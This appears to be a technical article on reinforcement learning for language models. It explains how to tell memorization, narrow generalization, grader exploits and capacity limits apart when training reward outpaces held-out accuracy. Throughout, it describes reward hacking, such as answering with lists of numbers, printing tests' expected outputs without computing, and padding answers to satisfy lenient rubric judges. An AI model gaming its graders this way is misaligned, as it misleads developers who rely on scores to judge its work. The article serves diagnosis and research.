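# Reward exploitation or overfitting: explaining a gap between training reward and held-out accuracy in reinforcement learning

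## Training reward, held-out accuracy and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the tasks are often problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions with known results, programs that must pass a set of tests, or proofs that a computer can check. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check supplies the score. They track two measures during training. Training reward is the average score on the problems the model trains on, and held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training.

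Training reward and held-out accuracy usually rise together at first, but training reward often keeps rising after held-out accuracy has stalled or begun to fall. The gap is training reward minus held-out accuracy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths. After the fifth pass through the training problems, the model's success rate on them rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while held-out accuracy stayed near 72%. Such a gap has several possible causes, and the curves alone are not enough to distinguish them.

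### One training step

Suppose a model is being trained to answer how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The model, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training program samples eight complete answers, or rollouts, at random from the policy, so they differ. Suppose two end in 24 and six end in some other number. A grader, here a short program that compares the final number with the stored solution, gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0.

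A standard way to learn from these eight numbers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method it replaced trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will earn, and measures each answer against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

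advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Two other terms limit how far the policy moves in one update and how far it moves from a reference model.

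This formula uses no information about an answer except its reward. Suppose one of the two rewarded rollouts had listed every number from 20 to 30, and a loose matching rule had accepted it because the list included 24. Its advantage would still be +1.73, and the policy would become more likely to answer with lists.

If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, call a problem saturated when the policy solves it almost every time. They point out that the learning signal shrinks with the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)) for a success probability p. This is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so the policy learns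 little from problems it almost always or almost never solves.

### How each curve is computed

A real training step handles many problems at once. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used 16 problems per step with eight rollouts each. The mean of those 128 rewards is one point on the training-reward curve. The points vary from step to step because each comes from a different small set of problems.

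An epoch is one full pass through the training problems. The run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues lasted 20 epochs with eight rollouts per problem in each, so the policy attempted every problem 160 times. The grader scores each rollout before the policy trains on it, so the training reward in the first epoch comes from problems on which the policy has not yet trained. Familiarity with a particular problem can raise the training reward only from the second epoch on, unless the training set contains duplicates.

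To measure held-out accuracy, Wang and colleagues randomly set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection. Every 20 steps, they sampled eight answers to each problem and averaged the grades. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method in far larger runs, with 1,000 held-out problems, 16 answers to each and a measurement every 100 steps. It also tested its models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems were not from the training collection. Researchers call both kinds of test held-out, but a policy may improve on new problems from the training source without improving on a competition from elsewhere.

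Even when the training and held-out problems come from the same source and are graded by the same answer check, the two curves may not be directly comparable. Wang and colleagues sampled training rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 and held-out answers at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and a lower setting often improves accuracy on a single attempt. The two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, held-out accuracy was roughly three points above training success at the fifth epoch and about five points below it by the end. The size of a gap at one moment therefore means little, and an explanation needs to account for its growth.

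### Pass@1 and pass@k

The accuracy described so far is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Training reward is the same quantity on the training problems, with the training grader deciding what counts as correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

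A problem that the policy solves one time in eight has a pass@8 of about 66%, and a pass@256 that rounds to 100%.

In practice p is unknown, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n ≥ k answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. One of their models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample and 77.5% within 100 samples. Training can raise pass@1, which measures how reliably a policy solves problems, while lowering pass@k at large k, which measures how many problems it can solve at all.

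### Overfitting and reward hacking

The word overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with the right answers. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines it as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". The training error is the model's average loss on the examples it learned from, and the generalization error is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute the generalization error exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples withheld at random. The generalization gap is the difference between the fit on training data and the fit on test data, and a later chapter, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, describes a model with a large gap as overfitting.

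The textbook illustrates overfitting with a student who memorizes the answers to old exam papers, so she scores perfectly on reused questions but may be unable to answer new ones. The comparison assumes that old and new questions come from the same distribution and are marked the same way. Overfitting in this sense is not always harmful. The best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data. If the gap widens while held-out accuracy stays level, the extra training wastes computing time but does not make the model worse at new problems.

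Reward hacking has a different origin. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The designer of a system wants a policy that earns a high true reward, but trains it on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

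J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2).

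*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the definition to language models. The grader's reward is the proxy, and correctness is the true reward. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The average reward can therefore rise while the probability of a correct answer falls.

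The definition by Skalse and colleagues requires the true reward to fall, so a true reward that merely stays level does not count. Hackability is a property of the two rewards, and a very common one. If policies can choose among actions at random in any proportions, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Knowing that a grader is hackable therefore reveals little about a particular run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same objection, that hackability leaves open whether the trained policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by the policy's performance. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a model starts at 20% correct, climbs to 40% and slips back to 35% while its proxy reward keeps rising.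 If the starting model is the base policy, this is not reward hacking by the second definition, although the drop from 40% to 35% is the kind of change that Skalse and colleagues describe.

Overfitting is a difference between scores on two sets of problems under the same measure of success, while reward hacking is a difference between scores on the same problems under two measures. The usual plot of a training run can mix the two differences, because training reward is the training grader's score on training problems, while held-out accuracy comes from other problems and sometimes from another grader.

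This is why the same pattern is called both overfitting and reward hacking. Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe their diverging curves as an overfitting pattern. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For runs where reward is up and evaluation is down, the book's troubleshooting guide refers readers to the chapter on reward hacking and lists the components of the reward among the first things to check. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) combines the two terms, calling high training reward without matching test accuracy "implicit reward overfitting". Verma's case at least includes a fall in accuracy, which the definition by Skalse and colleagues requires. But a fall on held-out problems would not by itself show that correctness also fell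 on the training problems, where the reward rises.

### Four explanations and their remedies

Four explanations compete for a growing gap.

- Memorization: the policy has improved on particular training problems, and the gain does not carry over to fresh problems of the same kind.
- Narrow fit: the gain carries over to fresh problems from the training source but not to problems from elsewhere.
- Grader exploit: the policy has learned a way of answering that the training grader rewards although the task is not done.
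- Capacity limit: the policy is too weak, or has too few parameters, to learn the general solution by the training given, and picks up reward by whatever lesser means it can learn.

More than one explanation can be true of the same run. A capacity limit can't explain a large gap by itself. A model too simple for its task underfits, doing poorly on both training and held-out problems, so the gap is small. A large gap appears only if the policy still finds some way to improve on the training problems that fails on the held-out ones.

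The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Fresh problems help a policy that has memorized the old ones, and problems from more varied sources help one with a narrow fit. Neither helps much if the grader is at fault, because the policy can keep practising the exploit on new problems scored by the same grader. A better grader prevents this, but a policy can memorize correct answers even under a perfect grader. A larger model costs more, and while it may learn a general solution that a smaller one could not, it may also be better at memorizing and at finding the grader's mistakes.

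The easiest response is to stop the run at the point of highest held-out accuracy, which requires no diagnosis. This keeps the best policy so far but doesn't fix the underlying problem, so it gives up whatever a corrected run might have gained. It also depends on measuring held-out accuracy correctly. If the faulty training grader also scores the held-out problems, an exploit that works on unseen problems raises both training reward and measured held-out accuracy, so there may be no drop to show when to stop.

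## Splitting the gap by problem set and by grader

Training reward and held-out accuracy can be measured on different problems and with different graders. Changing one at a time separates the part of the gap due to the problems from the part due to the grader.

Let R(P, G) be the policy's mean score on problem set P under grader G. T stands for the training problems, H for fresh problems from the same source, and B for an outside benchmark. The training grader is g, and s is a stronger grader that plays no part in training. The gap between training reward and benchmark accuracy is then R(T, g) − R(B, s). Adding and subtracting R(T, s) and R(H, s) leaves its value unchanged and gives

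R(T, g) − R(B, s) = [R(T, g) − R(T, s)] + [R(T, s) − R(H, s)] + [R(H, s) − R(B, s)]

- Grader error is R(T, g) − R(T, s). Two graders score the same answers to the same problems. If s is always right, this is the share of answers that g wrongly accepts minus the share that g wrongly rejects.
- Memorization is R(T, s) − R(H, s). One grader scores problems the policy has trained on and fresh ones of the same kind.
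- Narrow fit is R(H, s) − R(B, s). One grader scores two sets of unseen problems, one from the training source and one from elsewhere.

This method has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, and split the resulting loss of accuracy into three parts in the same way. Models lost 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The new images were probably slightly harder. Overfitting to the old images is a less likely cause, because the models that did best on them also did best on the new ones and tended to lose less. When the new ImageNet set included only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

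Similarly, a set H that someone writes or collects after training may be harder than T, and the resulting gap would look like memorization. Setting problems aside at random before training, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this. Sampling error remains, and for 1,000 problems it is at most about three points either way at 95% confidence.

None of the three terms isolates a capacity limit, because each compares two scores of the same policy, and finding a capacity limit requires comparing different policies. Whatever a weak policy learns in place of the general solution appears under one of the three terms, but a policy that could have learned the general solution and didn't might have exactly the same four scores. Detecting a capacity limit requires a second run with a larger model on the same problems and the same grader.

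### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | R(T, g) | R(T, s) | R(H, s) | R(B, s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| End | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The gap widens by 0.40. Grader error grows from 0 to 0.15, memorization from 0 to 0.10, and narrow fit from 0.10 to 0.25. Training reward rises by 0.45, but accuracy on the outside benchmark rises by only 0.05.

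Narrow fit is the hardest of the three to interpret. The benchmark was harder by 0.10 from the start, and scores on hard problems may rise more slowly even when a policy is improving generally. The growth of 0.15 is therefore an upper estimate of narrow fit unless H and B are about equally difficult.

### Changing the problems before the grader

Suppose the training grader also scores the fresh problems, and R(H, g) is 0.40 at the start and 0.72 at the end. It is now possible to change the problems first and the grader second:

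R(T, g) − R(H, g) = 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13

R(H, g) − R(H, s) = 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12

Memorization is now 0.13 instead of 0.10, and grader error is 0.12 instead of 0.15. The sum is 0.25 either way.

Grader error is 0.03 higher on the training problems than on fresh ones. This difference measures exploits tied to particular training problems. For example, if the stored solution to one problem is wrong, the policy can learn to give that wrong answer. A policy that writes programs can learn the outputs that one problem's tests expect and print them without computing anything. Both are memorization as well as grader exploits, so the order of the steps determines whether the 0.03 is counted as one or the other. By contrast, a trick such as listing many numbers also works on fresh problems and raises grader error on both sets.

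The 0.03 probably understates these exploits. If g never rejects a right answer, it accepts half of the wrong answers on the training problems, where 30% of answers are wrong, and three in ten on the fresh problems, where 40% are wrong. A trick that worked equally well on both sets would produce more grader error on the fresh problems, because more of the answers there are wrong. It therefore helps to compare the share of wrong answers that g accepts on each set, as well as the difference in scores.

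Banks face the same problem of order when they explain why two forecasts of credit losses differ, as Mei and Lin (2026) describe in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. An analyst replaces one input at a time and records how much the forecast changes. These changes always add up to the total difference, but each input's share depends on the order of replacement. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages each input's share over all possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among several changes in the data. Averaging over the two orders in the invented example gives 0.135 for grader error and 0.115 for memorization.

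The average is less useful for diagnosis because it hides the 0.03. It is also limited in practice because, as Mei and Lin point out, every intermediate combination of inputs has to make sense. If narrow fit is added as a third change, some orders require benchmark problems that the policy has trained on, and an ordinary run has none.

### Exploits that leave no gap

If the training grader also scores the held-out problems, the measured gap is R(T, g) − R(H, g), and an exploit that works on any problem cancels out. In an extreme case, g might give 0.85 on both sets and s 0.50 on both. The measured gap would be zero, and the held-out curve would look like excellent generalization.

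Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, says of judging models that new problems scored by the same judge can reveal memorization but miss a shortcut that works on both old and new problems. More data from the same grader may not help either, because Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete record of a training run can be insufficient to determine which answers were correct.

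*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The training grader was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question (a rubric). The stronger grader was a panel of three leading models using the same rubrics. Both graders scored the trained model's answers to 300 held-out questions per subject, which gives R(H, g) and R(H, s).

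GPT-4o-mini's score on these unseen questions peaked at or next to the final measurement, while the panel's score peaked in the middle of the run. GPT-4o-mini's held-out score alone would have given no reason to stop training. When a more accurate judge supplied the reward, the two scores stayed close.

When the same grader scores both problem sets, a widening gap is therefore evidence of memorization or of exploits that work only on the training problems. A general exploit can't explain that gap, but the run may still contain one.

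The grader error term also leaves out any errors that g and s share. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical model trained with the more accurate judge. Judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things and seldom penalized errors or padding. A stronger grader with the same rubric would also seldom penalize them, so R(T, g) − R(T, s) would not capture this failure.

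### Subtracting the starting gap

Wahi calls the proxy reward minus the true reward the signed proxy gap. In the notation used here, it is R(P, g) − R(P, s) for a problem set P. The gap may exist before training begins, because a grader can be too generous even to the untrained model. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting how much the gap grew during training, which is the gap minus its value for the starting policy.

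The signed proxy gap depends on the scale of the scores. A grader that adds the same constant to every true score has a nonzero gap, yet it ranks all answers correctly, and training on it does no harm. Wahi warns against comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks and recommends always reporting both scores.

Wahi also gives a limit on how much the gap can grow. If the grader's error on any single answer lies within a range of width M, then

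|growth of the gap| ≤ M √(d/2)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. For a right-or-wrong grader that never rejects a right answer, M is 1. The growth of 0.15 in the invented example then needs a d of at least 0.045, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 65% of the time. Holding the policy close to its starting point therefore rules out a large exploit only if the policy hardly moves at all.

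Subtracting the starting gap corrects only for a constant difference, and differences in difficulty do not stay constant. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that an early network scored 88.5% on the original test images and 11.0 points less on new ones, while the best network scored 98.4% and 2.9 points less. A gap between an easier and a harder problem set can therefore shrink or grow as a model improves, even if the model memorizes nothing.

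### Applying the split to the Rubric Dropout runs

Papers rarely report all the scores needed for the split, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report more of them than most in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and science questions with rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on an outside benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers. Their proposed remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion.

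In the medical run without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged a training reward of 98.0 out of 100 over steps 400 to 600. On the outside benchmark, HealthBench-Hard, the gold judge gave it 28.2, and GPT-4o-mini's score was 40.3 points higher, at 68.5. The total gap splits into two parts:

98.0 − 28.2 = (98.0 − 68.5) + (68.5 − 28.2), or 69.8 = 29.5 + 40.3

The 40.3 and 29.5 points do not cleanly separate grader error from memorization and narrow fit, because a grader here is a judge together with a rubric, and the rubrics differ. The training rubrics average about 30 criteria. The HealthBench-Hard rubrics average about 12, were written by physicians, and share no criteria with the training rubrics. The scores of 98.0 on the training rubrics and 68.5 on the HealthBench-Hard rubrics are therefore not on a common scale, and an unknown part of the 29.5 comes from the change of rubric.

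The 40.3 figure is a fairer comparison because both judges scored the same answers against the same rubrics. Their disagreements were almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the criteria when the gold judge did not, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. But much of this gap was already there at the start of the run, when it was 29 points. It then grew by about 15 points, to 44.

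Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two curves, not the size of the gap. The gold score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72. A judge that is too generous by a fixed amount can't make the curves diverge, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a gold judge could if its errors changed with the policy's style.

These scores can't separate memorization from narrow fit, because the gold judge never scored the training questions and neither judge scored fresh questions from the training source. The 600 steps covered about 1.3 passes through the training questions, so the first pass ended near step 460. The gold score began to fall around step 240, before any question had repeated, so memorized questions can't explain the start of the decline. The policy could still have adapted to criteria such as "well-organized", which recur in many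 rubrics.

Comparing runs within one subject is safer because the rubrics stay the same. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter runs, with R(B, g) calculated from the published averages.

| Run | R(T, g) | R(B, g) | R(B, s) | R(T, g) − R(B, g) | R(B, g) − R(B, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 98.0 | 68.5 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Medical, about 50% dropout | 97.6 | 68.5 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 38.4 |
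| Science, no dropout | 94.8 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 7.2 | 37.2 |
| Science, about 50% dropout | 95.7 | 86.9 | 57.4 | 8.8 | 29.5 |

Dropout raised the gold score by about two points in medicine and seven in science. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers did not change in medicine and fell slightly in science. A team that used only its training judge, even on an outside benchmark, would have concluded that dropout did not help. Each row is a single training run, so the small difference in medicine may be due to chance.

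The effect of model capacity is hard to infer from these averages, as the smaller models show. Without dropout, the medical runs with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had almost the same training reward, between 96.9 and 98.0, but gold scores of 16.3, 23.2 and 28.2. The judges' disagreement was largest for the smallest model, at 50.0 points. Weaker models may have relied more on exploiting the judge. They may also have started with lower gold scores and a wider gap, and the averages do not separate these two explanations.

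### False gaps from measurement

Some gaps come from the way researchers record the scores. Most of these disappear if researchers use a saved copy of the policy to sample new answers to random problems from T, H and B with identical settings, and grade them all the same way. The training log is a poor substitute for R(T, g) for several reasons.

The logged reward may not equal accuracy. In *RAVEC* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, the reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times valid formatting, so a policy can gain up to 0.10 by learning only the format. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length. Before the length penalty, a rise in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the average reward from −0.20 to 0.20, which is twice as large an increase.

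The log may also leave out some of the problems. *DAPO* discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. If a policy always solves half of the training problems and solves each of the others 50% of the time, its true mean is 0.75, but the mean of the filtered batch is about 0.50.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept only problems that the current policy solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The average failure rate in its batches stayed near 0.5 throughout training, although later batches were increasingly hard for the original model. A training curve from such batches stays flat while the policy improves, so it can hide a real gap. Researchers can correct the curve afterwards only if the log records what the filter removed. The logs for *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026),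 a study of multilingual training, did not record this, so the actual mix of training problems cannot be recovered.

Differences in sampling settings can make the gap grow during training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that an untrained model's accuracy drops at temperatures above 1.0, while the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning stays fairly stable. If training rollouts use a high temperature and held-out answers use a low one, and the high temperature lowers the untrained policy's score by 0.10 but doesn't affect the trained policy's, the gap grows by 0.10. Subtracting the starting gap doesn't correct for this, because the effect of temperature changes during training. Using equal temperatures may not be enough, because other settings also affect randomness. *DAPO* tests its models at a temperature of 1.0 but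 samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, which makes answers less random.

One sampled answer per problem and the mean of eight both estimate pass@1 without bias, but the single answer is noisier. On a competition with 30 problems, sampling alone can give a standard error of about nine points with one answer per problem, compared with about three with eight. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements then overstates held-out accuracy and makes later measurements look like a decline.

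Eight answers are still few for judging one problem. Chen and colleagues note that eight rollouts can measure a success rate only in steps of one eighth. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. If someone retests only the problems with perfect scores in the log, accuracy will usually fall, even if the policy has memorized nothing.

Finally, grading programs differ in where they search the policy's text for the answer to compare with the solution. One may accept the right number anywhere in the working, and so give credit when it appears only as an intermediate step. Another may check only an answer box and miss a correct answer in the last sentence.

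Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters by scoring the same outputs with two programs. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with a program that read only the answer box, but 9.8 points with one that also recognized answers in the text. The untrained model had often written the right letter outside the box, and training moved it inside. Across four pairs of untrained and trained 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics disappeared when answers outside the box also counted. The effect depends on the model and its training, and it almost vanished in a 32-billion-parameter pair whose untrained model already used the box when asked.

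Lyu's 20.8-point difference is the growth of a signed proxy gap, where g is the box-only program and s is the more flexible one. The gap grew because g stopped rejecting right answers, not because it accepted more wrong ones. Growth in grader error is evidence of an exploit only when false positives cause it, so a re-grading should count false positives and false negatives separately.

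## Memorizing the training problems

A model that learns from worked examples can memorize them because its training text contains the answers. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, only the grader has the stored solution, and the policy learns from the scores of its own attempts. It can therefore memorize only what it has already written.

Rewarding a rollout makes all of its tokens more likely, so the policy may learn to repeat its final answer, its reasoning, or a false statement made along the way. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that GRPO training made models memorize false statements from rewarded rollouts, and the models became less likely to choose "None of the above" in multiple-choice questions about those statements. The effect was stronger when few of a question's rollouts were correct. This may be because a correct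 rollout has an advantage of +2.65 when it is the only correct one of eight, but only +0.38 when seven are correct. The models retained early false statements as they memorized new ones. A penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced the memorization score by only 0.52 points on average.

The definition of memorization covers both a policy that has stored "24" as the answer to the divisor problem and a policy that has learned to solve that problem reliably by one method, if that training does not help with other problems. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

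### How much a reward can teach

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so one visit to a problem, a group of eight rollouts, provides at most eight. Identifying one of the 900 three-digit numbers takes log₂ 900 bits, or about ten. One visit is therefore not enough to reliably teach a policy a three-digit answer it knows nothing about.

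The general argument comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article about LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. The update from one rollout is a product, G = S × A. S is the change to the weights that would make the rollout more likely, and A is the advantage. The training program can compute S from the policy and the rollout without consulting the grader, so only A depends on the reward function R. The update therefore can't contain more information about R than A does:

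I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information the update gives about R, conditional on everything earlier in training. H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to encode its value. If A can take only B values, H(A) is at most log₂ B, which is one bit for two values. GRPO computes each advantage from the rewards of a whole group, but the eight advantages together depend on only eight rewards.

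Thinking Machines applied this to a run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 rollouts for each. The run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had 3 million parameters. Supervised learning supplies information with every token, so an answer of several thousand tokens can provide far more than one reward. The essay *bits per sample* also argues that, for most of training, reinforcement learning gets much less information from each sample than supervised learning does.

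One bit per reward is a maximum, and most rewards carry less. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is one half and falls towards 0 as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. The table shows how much depends on how often the policy already gives the rewarded answer.

| Chance of giving the answer | Bits needed to single it out | Average bits per reward | Chance of a success in eight rollouts |
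|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 900 | 9.8 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.29 | 34% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.72 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

A policy that guesses blindly among 900 numbers gets about a tenth of a bit of information from eight rollouts, rather than eight bits. With eight rollouts per visit to the problem, it needs more than a hundred visits on average to guess the right number once. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this kind of task with 60 training runs on memorizing a random number between 1 and N. The results fit the prediction that the number of attempts needed to learn from right-or-wrong rewards is proportional to N, rather than log N.

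An answer that the policy already gives 5% of the time is much easier to memorize. The policy's existing preferences supply more than half of the ten bits, and about one visit in three contains a success. That success has a large advantage, so training on it makes the answer more likely. If the answer's probability reaches 20%, five visits in six will contain at least one success.

These figures are upper limits on what a policy can learn, and it may learn less. As Thinking Machines point out, a policy that never earns a reward learns nothing, however many attempts it makes. One update may also use little of the available information, and updates on other problems may undo it. The rewards may instead teach a general method that lets the policy work out the answer without storing it. The limit is also loose in a long run, since twenty epochs with eight rollouts each allow up to 160 bits per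 problem, far more than a three-digit answer requires.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on maths. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight rollouts per copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts.

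The untrained model could usually do everything except the last step, a cube root. It gave the slightly imprecise stored answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of 128 samples. Singling out that answer took only about four bits of information, and at this rate the first training step would already have contained about 64 successes.

Training accuracy leveled off near 100% before step 100, but accuracy on unseen problems kept rising. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a separate run on a single geometry problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. That run's best average was 35.7%, compared with 17.6% before training and 35.9% for a run on 1,209 problems.

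After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the policy's answers to the sail problem became long strings of multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 it still solved 74% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the geometry run, the gibberish appeared after about 1,800 steps.

The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct, but the training objective included a small bonus for varied output, which produced occasional mistakes. A single wrong answer in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, so even rare mistakes caused sizable updates. Without the bonus, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

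This policy fitted its training problem completely, and eventually in a visibly abnormal way, without losing accuracy on other problems. The final gap of about 26 points between training accuracy and MATH-500 accuracy therefore does not indicate harm. Training accuracy had stopped rising long before, and the gap shrank because MATH-500 accuracy rose with further training on the same problem.

However, better reasoning explains only part of the gain on unseen problems. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded only the correct answer format, training on the same problem still raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding the correct answer raised it to 72.8%, so a reward that ignored correctness produced about four fifths of the gain. A judging model that ignored the answer box gave the untrained model almost the same score, 35.8%, so the low starting score was not due to right answers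 left outside the box. A more likely cause is that around 40% of the untrained model's answers ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a result.

### Answers stored before reinforcement learning

MATH-500 is also a doubtful test of this model family, because the models may have seen its problems during pretraining. Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math that had improved on MATH-500 after training with meaningless rewards. They gave the model only the beginning of each question and measured how well it could complete the question and answer it. On questions it got right only after training, the model showed signs of having memorized MATH-500 but not LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark they used as a leak-free comparison.

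They also tracked the probability the model gave to correct answers while it was being rewarded for wrong ones. On MATH-500 that probability rose, even as the model became worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Meta's Llama model became worse at predicting both the correct answers and the full text. When Yan and colleagues strengthened or weakened the activity of certain neurons in Qwen's middle layers, the gains on contaminated problems grew or shrank. This is evidence that training had made stored answers easier to retrieve. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found similar signs of contamination in the later Qwen3 models.

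Retrieval of this kind differs from memorizing the training problems because the answers were in the model before reinforcement learning began. It also narrows the measured gap instead of widening it, since remembered test answers raise held-out accuracy. A contaminated test can therefore hide a real gap.

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) warns against testing training methods only on Qwen2.5-Math. The one-example experiment gave much smaller gains on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on the sail problem alone raised that model's benchmark average from 17.5% to 19.0%, nearly as high as the 19.8% it reached with 1,209 problems.

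### Learning wrong answers

Training problems with wrong answer keys give more direct evidence of memorization. A good general method will not produce the wrong answer that a faulty key requires, so a policy that earns rewards on many such problems has probably learned their answers individually.

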